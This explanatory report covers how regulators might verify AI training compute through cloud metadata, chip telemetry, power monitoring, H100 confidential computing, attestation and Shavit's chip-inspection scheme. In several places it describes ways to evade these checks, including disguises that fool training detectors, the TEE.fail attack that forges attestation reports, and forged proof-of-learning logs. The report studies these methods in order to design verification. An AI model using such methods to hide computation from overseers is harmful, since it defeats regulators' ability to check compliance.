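# Confidential computing and hardware-enabled verification as alternatives to inspecting cloud customers' AI workloads

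## What cloud providers can see, and what a verifier needs to know

Companies train and run the largest AI models in data centers full of accelerators, specialised processors such as NVIDIA's H100. Many developers own few or none of these chips and rent them from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. A customer's computing job, or workload, may be training, in which a model's internal numbers (its weights) change as it works through a large body of data, or inference, in which the finished model answers requests. Governments have begun to attach legal duties to very large training runs, which gives them a reason to ask how rented clusters are used. Customers have good reasons to keep their workloads private, because their code, data and weights are valuable and the data may include other people's secrets. Confidential computing and hardware-enabled verification are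 two families of techniques that might let a customer prove something about a workload without opening it to inspection.

Suppose a regulator in the European Union wants to know whether a customer used a rented cluster to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total number measures the size of a training run. Above that threshold, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The customer says the run stayed below the threshold and refuses to show any code or data. The customer is what the field calls the prover, the party that must show it follows a rule, and the regulator is the verifier, the party that checks. The cloud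 provider runs the chips, the network and the power supply, so it already knows a fair amount about the customer's workload.

### Three levels of visibility

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used cloud providers' privacy policies and interviews with six providers to work out how much providers can see of their customers' workloads. Their categories can be grouped into three levels.

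| Level | What the provider can record | What it helps to answer | Whose interest it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and hardware metadata | Chip-hours, chip types, network layout, total power | How much computing the customer could have done | The customer's identity, spending and scale |
| Activity signals | Each chip's utilisation, memory use and power over time; traffic between machines | What kind of job probably ran | Design details of the model |
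| Content | Code, data, weights, training settings | What the job actually did | Trade secrets, and the privacy of people in the data |

The first level is enough to settle many cases. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the rental time gives a ceiling on the operations a job could have used. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, if the chips average 34% of their peak speed. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would therefore take about 6,000 H100s for 90 days. A customer who rented 500 of them for a month had less than 3% of that capacity, or under a tenth even if the chips ran at peak speed throughout, so that cluster cannot have trained a model that reached the threshold, whatever code it ran. A customer who rented 6,000 for the full 90 days is harder to clear, because the same chip-hours could have gone into one large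 training run, ten small ones or a busy chatbot.

Only access to content is inspection in the ordinary sense. Heim and colleagues note that providers do not look at customers' data without permission unless cluster maintenance or the law requires it. Providers need billing metadata for bookkeeping anyway, though it shows who is buying and on what scale, and data-protection law applies where it names people. Activity signals are less clear-cut because providers can collect them without reading the customer's code, but Heim and colleagues warn that analysing some of this metadata could expose details of the customer's data. Experiments on classifying workloads suggest that this concern is justified.

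### Telling training from other work

Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy at "distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures". Ansari repeats the figure as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the experiment behind it tested whether classifiers could tell which neural network a job was running. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used 3,430 jobs from a supercomputer at MIT, all of them deep-learning jobs. The jobs came from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, who ran ten families of network in 26 variants on NVIDIA V100 chips and logged seven sensor readings per chip, including utilisation, memory, temperature and power. Weiss and colleagues picked the right network at least 95% of the time using simple averages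 of those readings.

The dataset contained no non-AI work and no inference, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Jobs that used several chips contributed one recording per chip, and the team split the data by recording. Pieces of the same job therefore probably landed in both the training set and the test set, which makes the task easier. So the 95% result is weak evidence that an undeclared training run can be caught. It is better evidence of a privacy problem, because seven coarse sensor readings were enough to identify which kind of network was running, and a developer may well regard that as a trade secret.

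Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's built-in counters can show a regulator that it is training a model. They read nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chips, from a laptop chip to the B200, and fed 30-second stretches to a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees. It separated training from inference and from non-AI work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining, with 98.2% accuracy. Its false-alarm rate was about 3%, so a provider with 1,000 non-training jobs would wrongly flag around 30 of them, which is a lot if each flag goes to a regulator.

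The method works because training, unlike inference, follows each forward pass through the network with a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights and takes about twice as much computation. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. Telling them apart still requires looking at how the readings change over time, because a snapshot is not enough. Of 286 non-training set-ups that Rahman and Tajdari tried on an H100, 35% fell within the range typical of training when judged only by how much arithmetic the chip did per byte of memory traffic.

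They then attacked their own classifier with 20 families of disguise, built over five rounds, and retrained it after each round. Once it had trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A real evader would use a new disguise, so the more informative test leaves one family out of the training data. In that test, the classifier detected an average of 95.2% of disguises designed without access to its inner workings, but between 43% and 87% of those designed with that knowledge. Disguises spread over several chips were the easiest to detect, at a rate of at least 99.6%, which is encouraging because large training runs need many chips. But the experiments used at most eight chips in one machine, and a run near the EU's threshold needs thousands.

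They also assumed that nobody forges the counters. This is reasonable when the tenant uses a virtual machine, because the provider controls the underlying software. It is less reasonable when the tenant rents "bare metal" and manages all the software, and it fails when the suspect owns the data center. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examines whether timed puzzles sent to the chip still yield a useful signal when neither the host machine nor the chip is trustworthy.

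Sensors outside the chip offer another way to identify workloads when the chip's counters may be forged. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from the classifier's training data. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power draw during the optimizer update, when the chip rewrites the model's weights. They also tested four ways of disguising training, each time fitting the detector on three and testing it on the fourth. It detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. For the hardest one, which mixed light training with ordinary inference, detection fell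 to between 48% and 88%, but adding a rule that checks for the dip raised it to at least 98%. The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

This was shown on one chip in one laboratory, and a real deployment would need an inspector with physical access to the machines. A probe could also expose the customer's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp themselves cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's architecture and weights.

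A slower meter on the building's supply would be less intrusive. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips alternate in unison between computing and exchanging results, about once a second, and the facility's power draw rises and falls with them. When many chips start or stop at once, power can swing by tens of megawatts, as it did during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. With two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests,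 training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% to 267% more compute.

These results are the most promising for a verifier who does not trust the operator, but they are also the least tested, because all the power traces were simulated. The detector looks for a repeating pattern in power use, so other machinery with a similar cycle can set it off. It does not cover training that avoids synchronised steps.

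### Rules that rest on self-reports

Lawmakers have so far relied on none of this. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of safety tests. Owners of clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, with fast enough networking, had to report the clusters and their locations. The order also called on cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report any who trained a model above the threshold. Heim and colleagues point out that the order specified no method for verifying what developers reported. The Department of Commerce proposed customer-identification rules in early 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

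The remaining threshold rules apply to developers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) lists the EU's threshold as in force and the UK's approach as non-statutory, and finds that neither addresses inference. Ansari's earlier survey of hardware mechanisms found that the EU, the UK and the US order had all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical check. Cloud providers must report child sexual abuse material and protect personal data, and in the EU the operators of data centers of 500 kilowatts or more must report their energy performance. None of these duties requires a provider to find out what a tenant is training. The regulator in the example would have the customer's own account, plus any records that the provider volunteers or a legal order can compel.

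### Two separate questions

To determine whether the customer crossed the line, a verifier must check whether the declared workload is what the prover says it is, and whether there is undeclared compute, meaning chips or jobs the prover has not reported. The two checks need different evidence. A customer could accurately document a small training run and carry out a larger one elsewhere, or on the same cluster in its spare hours.

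Customers could evade a compute threshold by splitting a run between providers. Heim and colleagues argue that if the threshold sits just above today's models, a next-generation model would need about ten times as much compute, so its developer would have to find more than ten large providers to stay under the threshold at each. This argument is reasonable for frontier developers, but a customer whose total compute is only slightly over the threshold could stay under it by using two providers.

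Spare capacity within a single machine is a subtler problem, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, put numbers on it. They assume a perfect power meter and let h stand for the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. Hidden work then runs into two limits, energy and machine time, and the lower one binds:

β(h) = min[ s·h + b, γ·(1 − h) ]

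Here β is the largest hidden computation that the meter cannot rule out, as a fraction of the operations the machine could have performed in the declared number format. The first term is the energy limit. The verifier does not know exactly how much energy an honest operation uses, so the prover can run the declared work with less energy than the verifier allows for and use the difference for hidden work. The slope s is the gap between the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, divided by the energy per hidden operation, and b is a similar allowance for uncertainty about idle power. The second term is the time left over for hidden work, where γ measures how much faster that work runs if it uses a more compact number format.

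On an NVIDIA A100, a declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers multiplied. A hidden 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51 picojoules and could run twice as fast. In the worst case, the declared work uses 42% of the machine's capacity and β is 1.16, which means the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's entire capacity in the declared format.

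That figure is an upper bound that perhaps no real schedule reaches, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed one that hid at least 0.41. With the strictest extra checks, including re-running the declared work under the same conditions, the bound drops to 0.059. The calculation also assumes that the declared work ran. A verifier needs an answer to the first question before power readings can help much with the second.

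### What makes a report believable

A verifier who wants to rely on a chip's own readings has to know that they are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say this would require counters that the operator cannot alter, a signature on every reading, and proof that nobody has swapped the monitoring software. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is any function built into or around a chip that reports on, verifies or limits the chip's use. HEMs use a few common components.

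A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Because the hash does not reveal the file, a customer can hand over the hash of its training code today, and a verifier can later check whether the code it is shown is the same. Firmware is the low-level software, normally signed by the chipmaker, that controls a chip. Anyone who can replace it may be able to falsify what the chip reports, including any log or operation counter on the chip. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter, and confidential computing means running a workload inside one. Remote attestation is a signed report from the hardware that shows a distant party which firmware, settings or software the machine loaded. The H100 can produce such a report.

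Together, these techniques would let the customer in the example commit to its code by hash, run it inside a TEE and send the regulator an attestation that the machine loaded only that code. Heim and colleagues think customers might one day use this method to prove that they ran a particular safety evaluation or left a particular dataset out of training. In 2024 they judged that the techniques had not yet been fully validated in production.

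All of this depends on the hardware resisting tampering by someone who has physical possession of it. Tamper-proof hardware is designed to block interference, while tamper-evident hardware is designed to show lasting traces of it, like a broken seal. Ansari argues that governance needs only tamper evidence, on the model of international nuclear inspections. Chipmakers would then have a lower standard to meet, but this approach works only if someone inspects the seals and broken ones have consequences.

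## Confidential computing on the NVIDIA H100

NVIDIA's Hopper graphics processing units (GPUs), which include the H100, were the first AI chips sold with built-in confidential computing. NVIDIA publishes few details of the security design, so researchers at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of it from patents, talks, NVIDIA's open-source driver code and their own experiments (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*).

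### One job from start to finish

Suppose a customer wants to run a chatbot on a rented H100 without letting the cloud provider see the model or the conversations. The job starts on the server's main processor, the CPU, because an H100 cannot run confidentially on its own. The CPU creates a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that is never available to the provider's software. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The customer sends its code and model weights to the virtual machine over an encrypted connection.

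The GPU has to start in a trustworthy state too. During secure boot, security processors on the chip check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it, which stops the provider from loading its own firmware. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, then negotiates a shared secret with the GPU. They use this secret to derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic, such as commands, data and error messages.

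The virtual machine's driver and the GPU need encryption keys because someone with access to the server could tap the connection between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU also cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly. The driver therefore encrypts each batch of data and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the GPU and the provider can read. The GPU copies the encrypted data from there and decrypts it. It sends answers back the same way.

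Inside the GPU, the data go into a protected region that can take up about 90% of its memory. A firewall stops the rest of the server from reading this region and hides most of the control registers, the small storage cells that hold the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million register addresses. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 returned other values, and no public document explains what each of them does. They also found that some message headers travel unencrypted between the driver and the GPU. An observer could use these headers to guess which type of command is running, but they do not expose the weights or the conversations.

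The GPU does not encrypt its memory, so the weights are stored in readable form in the protected region. NVIDIA relies on the firewall because this memory shares a sealed package with the processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, with a high chance of ruining the chip. NVIDIA considers such attacks impractical and does not try to defend against them. When a job ends, the GPU deletes the keys and overwrites the memory so that the next tenant cannot recover anything.

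### What the attestation report covers

Before sending secrets, the customer needs to know that the machine contains a real H100 with confidential mode switched on. NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture. At startup, the GPU measures its firmware and security settings, derives an attestation key, and signs a report with that key.

Software in the virtual machine checks the report. It collects a chain of five certificates, which links the attestation key to the chip's identity key and then, through two intermediate certificates, to NVIDIA's root certificate. The software uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a corrupted driver could supply a fake one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then turns to the report's 64 measurement records, each of which holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware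 or a configuration. The software compares these records with reference values downloaded from NVIDIA for the installed firmware and driver versions. If any record doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state.

None of the 64 records describes the customer's program. An H100 training a model and one serving a chatbot can both pass the same check, because their firmware and settings are the same. Evidence about the program has to come from the CPU, which signs a separate report on the software the virtual machine loaded at launch. A full check therefore needs both reports, each verified using a different company's keys. Intel offers a service that verifies both together.

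NVIDIA has a lot of power in this arrangement because it signs the firmware, certifies the chips, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. Most of the firmware is closed-source, so outsiders cannot confirm that a correctly signed version does only what NVIDIA describes. A regulator that already trusts NVIDIA may accept this, but a government that suspects NVIDIA of favouring a rival state would have little reason to.

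### Turning secrecy into evidence

By itself, confidential computing makes a verifier's job harder, because it is designed to keep the provider from seeing the customer's workload. According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), full confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters because they could reveal how a program behaves. Remote-management tools can report only the card's general health. These restrictions could remove many of the activity signals that a provider might otherwise use to tell training from inference, though a power meter outside the chip would still work.

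Providers may have to get used to confidential computing. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. Confidential computing for weights, code and data ranked fourth in importance. The experts want it to protect against theft, which is a good reason to adopt it but is unrelated to proving compliance.

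To prove compliance, the virtual machine must also attest a program that the prover and verifier have agreed on. More generally, trusted hardware can certify that a particular program produced an output while revealing only selected parts of the process (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

Suppose a tenant tells an auditor that a rented H100 only ran inference, but refuses to disclose the model. They could proceed like this:

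1. The tenant and the auditor agree on an inference program. The auditor reads its source code, checks that it cannot change the weights or load extra code, and computes the hash of the virtual machine image that contains it.
2. The tenant launches the image. The CPU signs a report containing the image's hash and a public key that the program has just created.
3. The program checks the GPU's attestation, loads the encrypted weights, computes their hash and starts answering requests.
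4. At the end, the program signs a short statement with its key. The statement gives the hash of the weights, the running time and the number of requests served.

| | In this example |
|---|---|
| What goes in | The agreed program, the tenant's weights and the users' requests |
| What the auditor learns | That the agreed program ran with a genuine H100 on approved firmware; the hash of the weights; the running time and number of requests |
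| What stays hidden | The weights, the requests and the answers |
| What the auditor must trust | The CPU maker's and NVIDIA's hardware, firmware and keys; its own review of the program; whoever has physical control of the machine |

If the tenant later hands over a model for safety testing, the auditor can use the hash of the weights to check that it is the same model that answered the requests. But the hash does not show how the tenant trained the model or how much compute that took.

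The review of the program is a weak point. The CPU's report covers what the virtual machine loaded at launch, so if the program lets the tenant add code afterwards, the hash will still match even if that code changes what the machine does. Real inference software is large and changes often, and someone would have to review each new version.

Even if everything works, the statement covers only one virtual machine while it was running. It gives the auditor no information about undeclared compute, whether on another rack or on the same GPU before and after the declared job.

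### Speed and scale

Confidential mode slows jobs down, and how much depends heavily on the software. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran two language models on a single H100 in Google's cloud. At a fixed rate of requests, confidential mode reduced the tokens (word fragments) generated per second by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. Wang and colleagues report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed in confidential mode. The wait for the first token rose by 22% and 28%. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests, so they advise operators of similar systems to start by reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity.

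Newer chips with tuned software do much better. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with eight B200s, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper, and ran each job on it with protection on and off. Inference lost about 1% to 3% of its speed with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have a commercial interest in low figures, but their paired runs are a sound method and they also report the unfavorable results.

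The slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU, while the GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed. Each command that the CPU sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, the protected system took 2.4 times as long as the unprotected one. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, the difference shrank to 4%.

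Confidential computing slows training more, because the chips constantly exchange results and have to encrypt them. On eight B200s, training took 11% to 13% longer in two set-ups and 24% longer in a third that used 8-bit numbers. If the 13% slowdown held for a large cluster, a 90-day training run would take about 12 extra days. A developer might accept that delay for security, but would probably resist if only a regulator benefited.

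Scale is a bigger obstacle than speed. When Gu and colleagues tested the H100, its software allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's white paper of August 2025 describes a Hopper mode that assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine. In this mode, data travel unencrypted over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that a physical attack could expose this traffic, but added that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to obtain.

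Blackwell also encrypts NVLink, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. NVIDIA (2025) listed only single-GPU modes for Blackwell in its August 2025 release notes, but Asad and Grunseid had the eight-GPU version running by June 2026. With a compatible CPU, Blackwell can also encrypt its connection to the CPU in hardware, which eliminates the staging buffer. Asad and Grunseid write that the hardware and driver support for this was not yet shipping on their system.

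The remaining limitation is communication between servers. In large clusters, GPUs normally exchange data directly with the network, but confidential mode blocks this. The data must instead go through the CPUs at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries only about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows a job. The 6,000 H100s needed to reach the EU's threshold in 90 days would fill 750 eight-GPU servers, and a Blackwell cluster for the same run, though smaller, would still span many. So the evidence that confidential computing is practical for jobs on one server does not cover the training runs that regulators care about most, which use hundreds of servers.

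### TEE.fail

All of these uses depend on attestation reports being genuine. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge the reports, using an attack they called *TEE.fail*. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of a comparable set-up at around $170,000.

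The team extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update and a fully trusted status. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for a confidential virtual machine that does not exist. The team also extracted signing keys from software inside an AMD confidential virtual machine with AMD's newest protections. They could defeat GPU attestation without breaking the H100's own security. Once they could forge the CPU's report, they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and run unprotected GPU jobs that passed the check.

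The 2026 paper by Gu and colleagues describes the same dependence. The confidential virtual machine has full power to configure the GPU, so anyone who compromises it also undermines the GPU's protection. In the auditor example, a tenant with a stolen key could train a model while sending a report, whose signatures pass the auditor's checks, that only the agreed inference program had run.

Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke Intel's older protected areas, but only on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, the type in current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

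Neither Intel nor AMD has promised a fix. In its notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD says the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and states that it plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel indicated an update cannot change the relevant hardware in current CPUs, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

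NVIDIA's position is more awkward because its August 2025 white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but lists protection against "basic" ones as a goal, including devices that tap a server's memory. TEE.fail counts as a basic attack under that description, though it defeated the protection through the CPU, which NVIDIA does not make. CyberInsider reported that the researchers notified Intel, AMD and NVIDIA between April and August 2025, and that all three acknowledged the findings.

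### Who holds the machine

Excluding physical attacks is defensible in the ordinary cloud business. A bank that rents GPUs mostly worries about hackers, other tenants and the provider's administrators, few of whom will ever open a server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that even here physical access is exactly the threat a TEE should withstand, because a TEE is supposed to separate the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it and the one that controls the data.

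The value of attestation for compliance checks depends on who holds the chips. A tenant who rents H100s from a large provider has no physical access to them, and would need an accomplice inside the data center to forge a report. If the regulator trusts the provider, attestation is still fairly good evidence. But some AI developers run their own data centers, and a government might have to prove that it is keeping to a treaty. Both own the servers and employ the technicians, so they can work on a machine for as long as they like. The party with a reason to cheat can then carry out an attack that needs physical access, and the attack's $1,000 cost is tiny compared with the price of a cluster.

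One defense is to accept reports only from known machines in secure locations. Chuang and colleagues write that several blockchain projects that rely on TEEs have begun to do this since the disclosure. Some check that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, and a stricter version accepts only listed CPUs. This improves security because a key stolen from an unlisted server elsewhere becomes useless.

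Physical security at the data center also matters. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. It also says the attack takes 15 minutes, so even a short lapse in security could be enough. Still, a big cloud provider has much to lose and little to gain from helping one tenant deceive a regulator, so I expect registration to work reasonably well there.

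If the prover owns the data center, it also employs the guards, so the verifier cannot rely on them to prevent tampering. Registration can show which machine signed a report, but not whether someone opened the machine beforehand. The verifier would also need its own inspectors on site, or an enclosure around the hardware that reveals or blocks attempts to open it.

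## Chip logs, random inspections and network records

If a data center's chips kept records, inspectors could check them later instead of watching the data center around the clock. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme based on such records. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The scheme is meant to let inspectors detect a large training run that breaks an agreed rule, even if a government is trying to hide it, without seeing the developer's code, data or weights.

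### From the chip to the inspector

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice of the weights, which changes with every training step. The scheme starts with the chip's firmware, which briefly freezes the chip at random times, copies its slice to storage that the prover controls, and computes a hash of the slice. The times have to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just beforehand. The firmware stores the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The weights stay with the prover. As with attestation, the verifier has to trust the chipmaker, which could hide a way to switch off the logging.

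The verifier can learn little about the training from a hash of one slice, so the prover also keeps a transcript of each run. The transcript contains the code and settings, the random seed, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved during the run. The verifier receives only hashes of these files, which commit the prover to one account of the run. Small runs need transcripts too, because a slice of weights does not reveal the size of the run it came from.

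The prover and verifier check a transcript on a small cluster that both trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The prover loads the real files, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes. It then starts from a checkpoint, repeats a short stretch of training and compares the result with the slice that the chip logged. The two need only match approximately, because repeating the same training steps gives slightly different numbers. The cluster can also measure whatever the rule covers, such as the total FLOP or the model's score on a test. The verifier learns the agreed measurements and whether the check passed, but never sees the data, settings or weights.

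This scheme fails if the prover can forge the hashes, and attestation alone cannot rule that out when the prover owns the machines. Shavit therefore proposes inspecting a random sample of chips. Inspectors visit the data center, or the prover removes the storage drives and ships the servers to a neutral site. The inspectors check the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering, without seeing any of the prover's files. Shavit expects most hardware attacks to leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide. That may be too optimistic, since the TEE.fail attack tapped a server's memory and might leave no mark on the processor.

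Inspectors can only draw a fair sample if they know about all the chips. Shavit proposes an international registry that would track each chip from the factory to its final owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips, so counting chips at the factory looks feasible. If chips disappeared on the way, the last registered holder would have to account for them. The registry would show how many chips each owner has, but not what they use them for.

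When a customer rents the chips, the cloud provider owns the hardware and can give inspectors access to it, but only the customer can supply the transcript. Providers' contracts would probably have to require customers to keep transcripts.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit gives a formula for the number of inspections:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))·(1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] · T_m/T

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
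- p is the desired probability of catching a run that breaks the rule.
- H is the size, in FLOP, above which the rule applies.
- a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the training run in days.
- C is the number of chips the prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.
- T_m is the length of the monitoring period in days.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and the rule applies above 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. An H100 can perform 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day, so a 30-day run of that size needs at least 3,819 chips, or 3.8% of the company's stock. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it saves at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Inspecting one chip at random therefore has about a 3.6% chance of finding evidence of the run. To have a 90% chance of finding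 it, inspectors must examine about 62 chips every 30 days, or 758 a year. Shavit's table lists 771, which matches the result if ln(1 − x) is approximated as −x, where x is the chance that inspecting one chip finds evidence.

The formula assumes that chips always run at full speed. Real training is slower and needs more chips, which makes it easier to catch. Shavit calculates that if the prover spreads a run over more months with fewer chips, the chance of detection falls by less than 5%, because the inspectors get more rounds.

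However, the guarantee only covers runs of at least 2H operations. A snapshot from the first H operations proves nothing, because the prover could have stopped there, so the formula counts only snapshots from the next H operations. A verifier who wants this guarantee for all runs above 10^25 FLOP has to set H at half that figure, which doubles the number of inspections.

Several companies might pool their chips for one run, leaving each with only a small share to hide. An international verifier could address this by treating the whole world as one prover. Shavit estimates that with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching runs on the scale of 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in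 2021.

The formula uses chip speed and the number of chips only as a product, so this stock is equivalent to 30 million H100s. That is also a plausible round number for the world's stock in 2026. But the largest training runs have grown a lot since 2023, so the table below adds a run of 10^27 FLOP, a rough guess at the size of a frontier run in 2026. It keeps Shavit's other assumptions.

| Runs the verifier wants to be sure of covering | H | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
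|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP or more (Shavit's estimate) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 232,000 | 232 |
| 10^27 FLOP or more (2026 frontier) | 5 × 10^26 | 4,600 | 5 |
| 10^25 FLOP or more (EU threshold) | 5 × 10^24 | 459,000 | 459 |

Five inspectors would be enough for the whole world, or about 50 if each could check only 100 chips a year. Enforcing a fixed threshold is much harder, because the number of inspections grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips. Even so, several hundred inspectors would not be unreasonable, and the scheme probably wouldn't fail because of staffing.

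### Can anyone check a transcript?

Checking transcripts is a bigger problem, and Shavit left it open. The scheme borrows from proof-of-learning, a 2021 method in which a developer saves checkpoints and a verifier repeats randomly chosen segments of training between them. Proof-of-learning was designed to expose people who falsely claim to have trained a model, but a cheater in Shavit's scheme did train the model, knows the true transcript, and may be willing to use more compute on a forgery than on the original run. Proof-of-learning has failed even at its original, easier task. *SciCheck* (2026) reports that later researchers showed how to construct logs that pass the check with less compute than honest training requires.

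*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses extra checks that make forgery harder. The verifier can require random starting weights and a random data order, or test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it was just trained on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested some of these defenses in 2023, and Baker and colleagues consider them powerful. But they stress that the experiments were limited and that nobody can rule out new attacks. For example, a prover could write training code that behaves in non-standard ways, so the verifier must check the code too.

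*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports the most practical later result. Its software records a small fingerprint of the weights and data at every update and repeats a random 1% of the updates. For a model with 2 billion parameters on two H100s, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the software running. In tests on data tampering, it detected nearly every change large enough to poison a model. However, the fast version depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption may be good enough for a research leaderboard, the software's intended use, but I would not rely on it against a government.

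*OVIG* (2026) allows for the slightly different numbers that an honest replay gives on a different type of chip. It compares gradients, the calculated directions for changing the weights, and sets the tolerance by measuring how much honest runs vary. This could make trusted clusters easier to run, since Shavit thought the verifier might need a separate cluster for each type of chip.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a trusted cluster, because they let a prover show mathematically that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. However, generating the proofs is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a whole 90-day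 training run would take the same hardware almost 250 years.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that such proofs hide the data and the model but not the training method, which is often a trade secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a kind of proof that takes less computation and shows that a finished model reaches a claimed score on agreed inputs. Because this proof covers only the finished model, the computation it needs does not depend on the length of the training run, but a regulator cannot use it to determine how much compute the run used.

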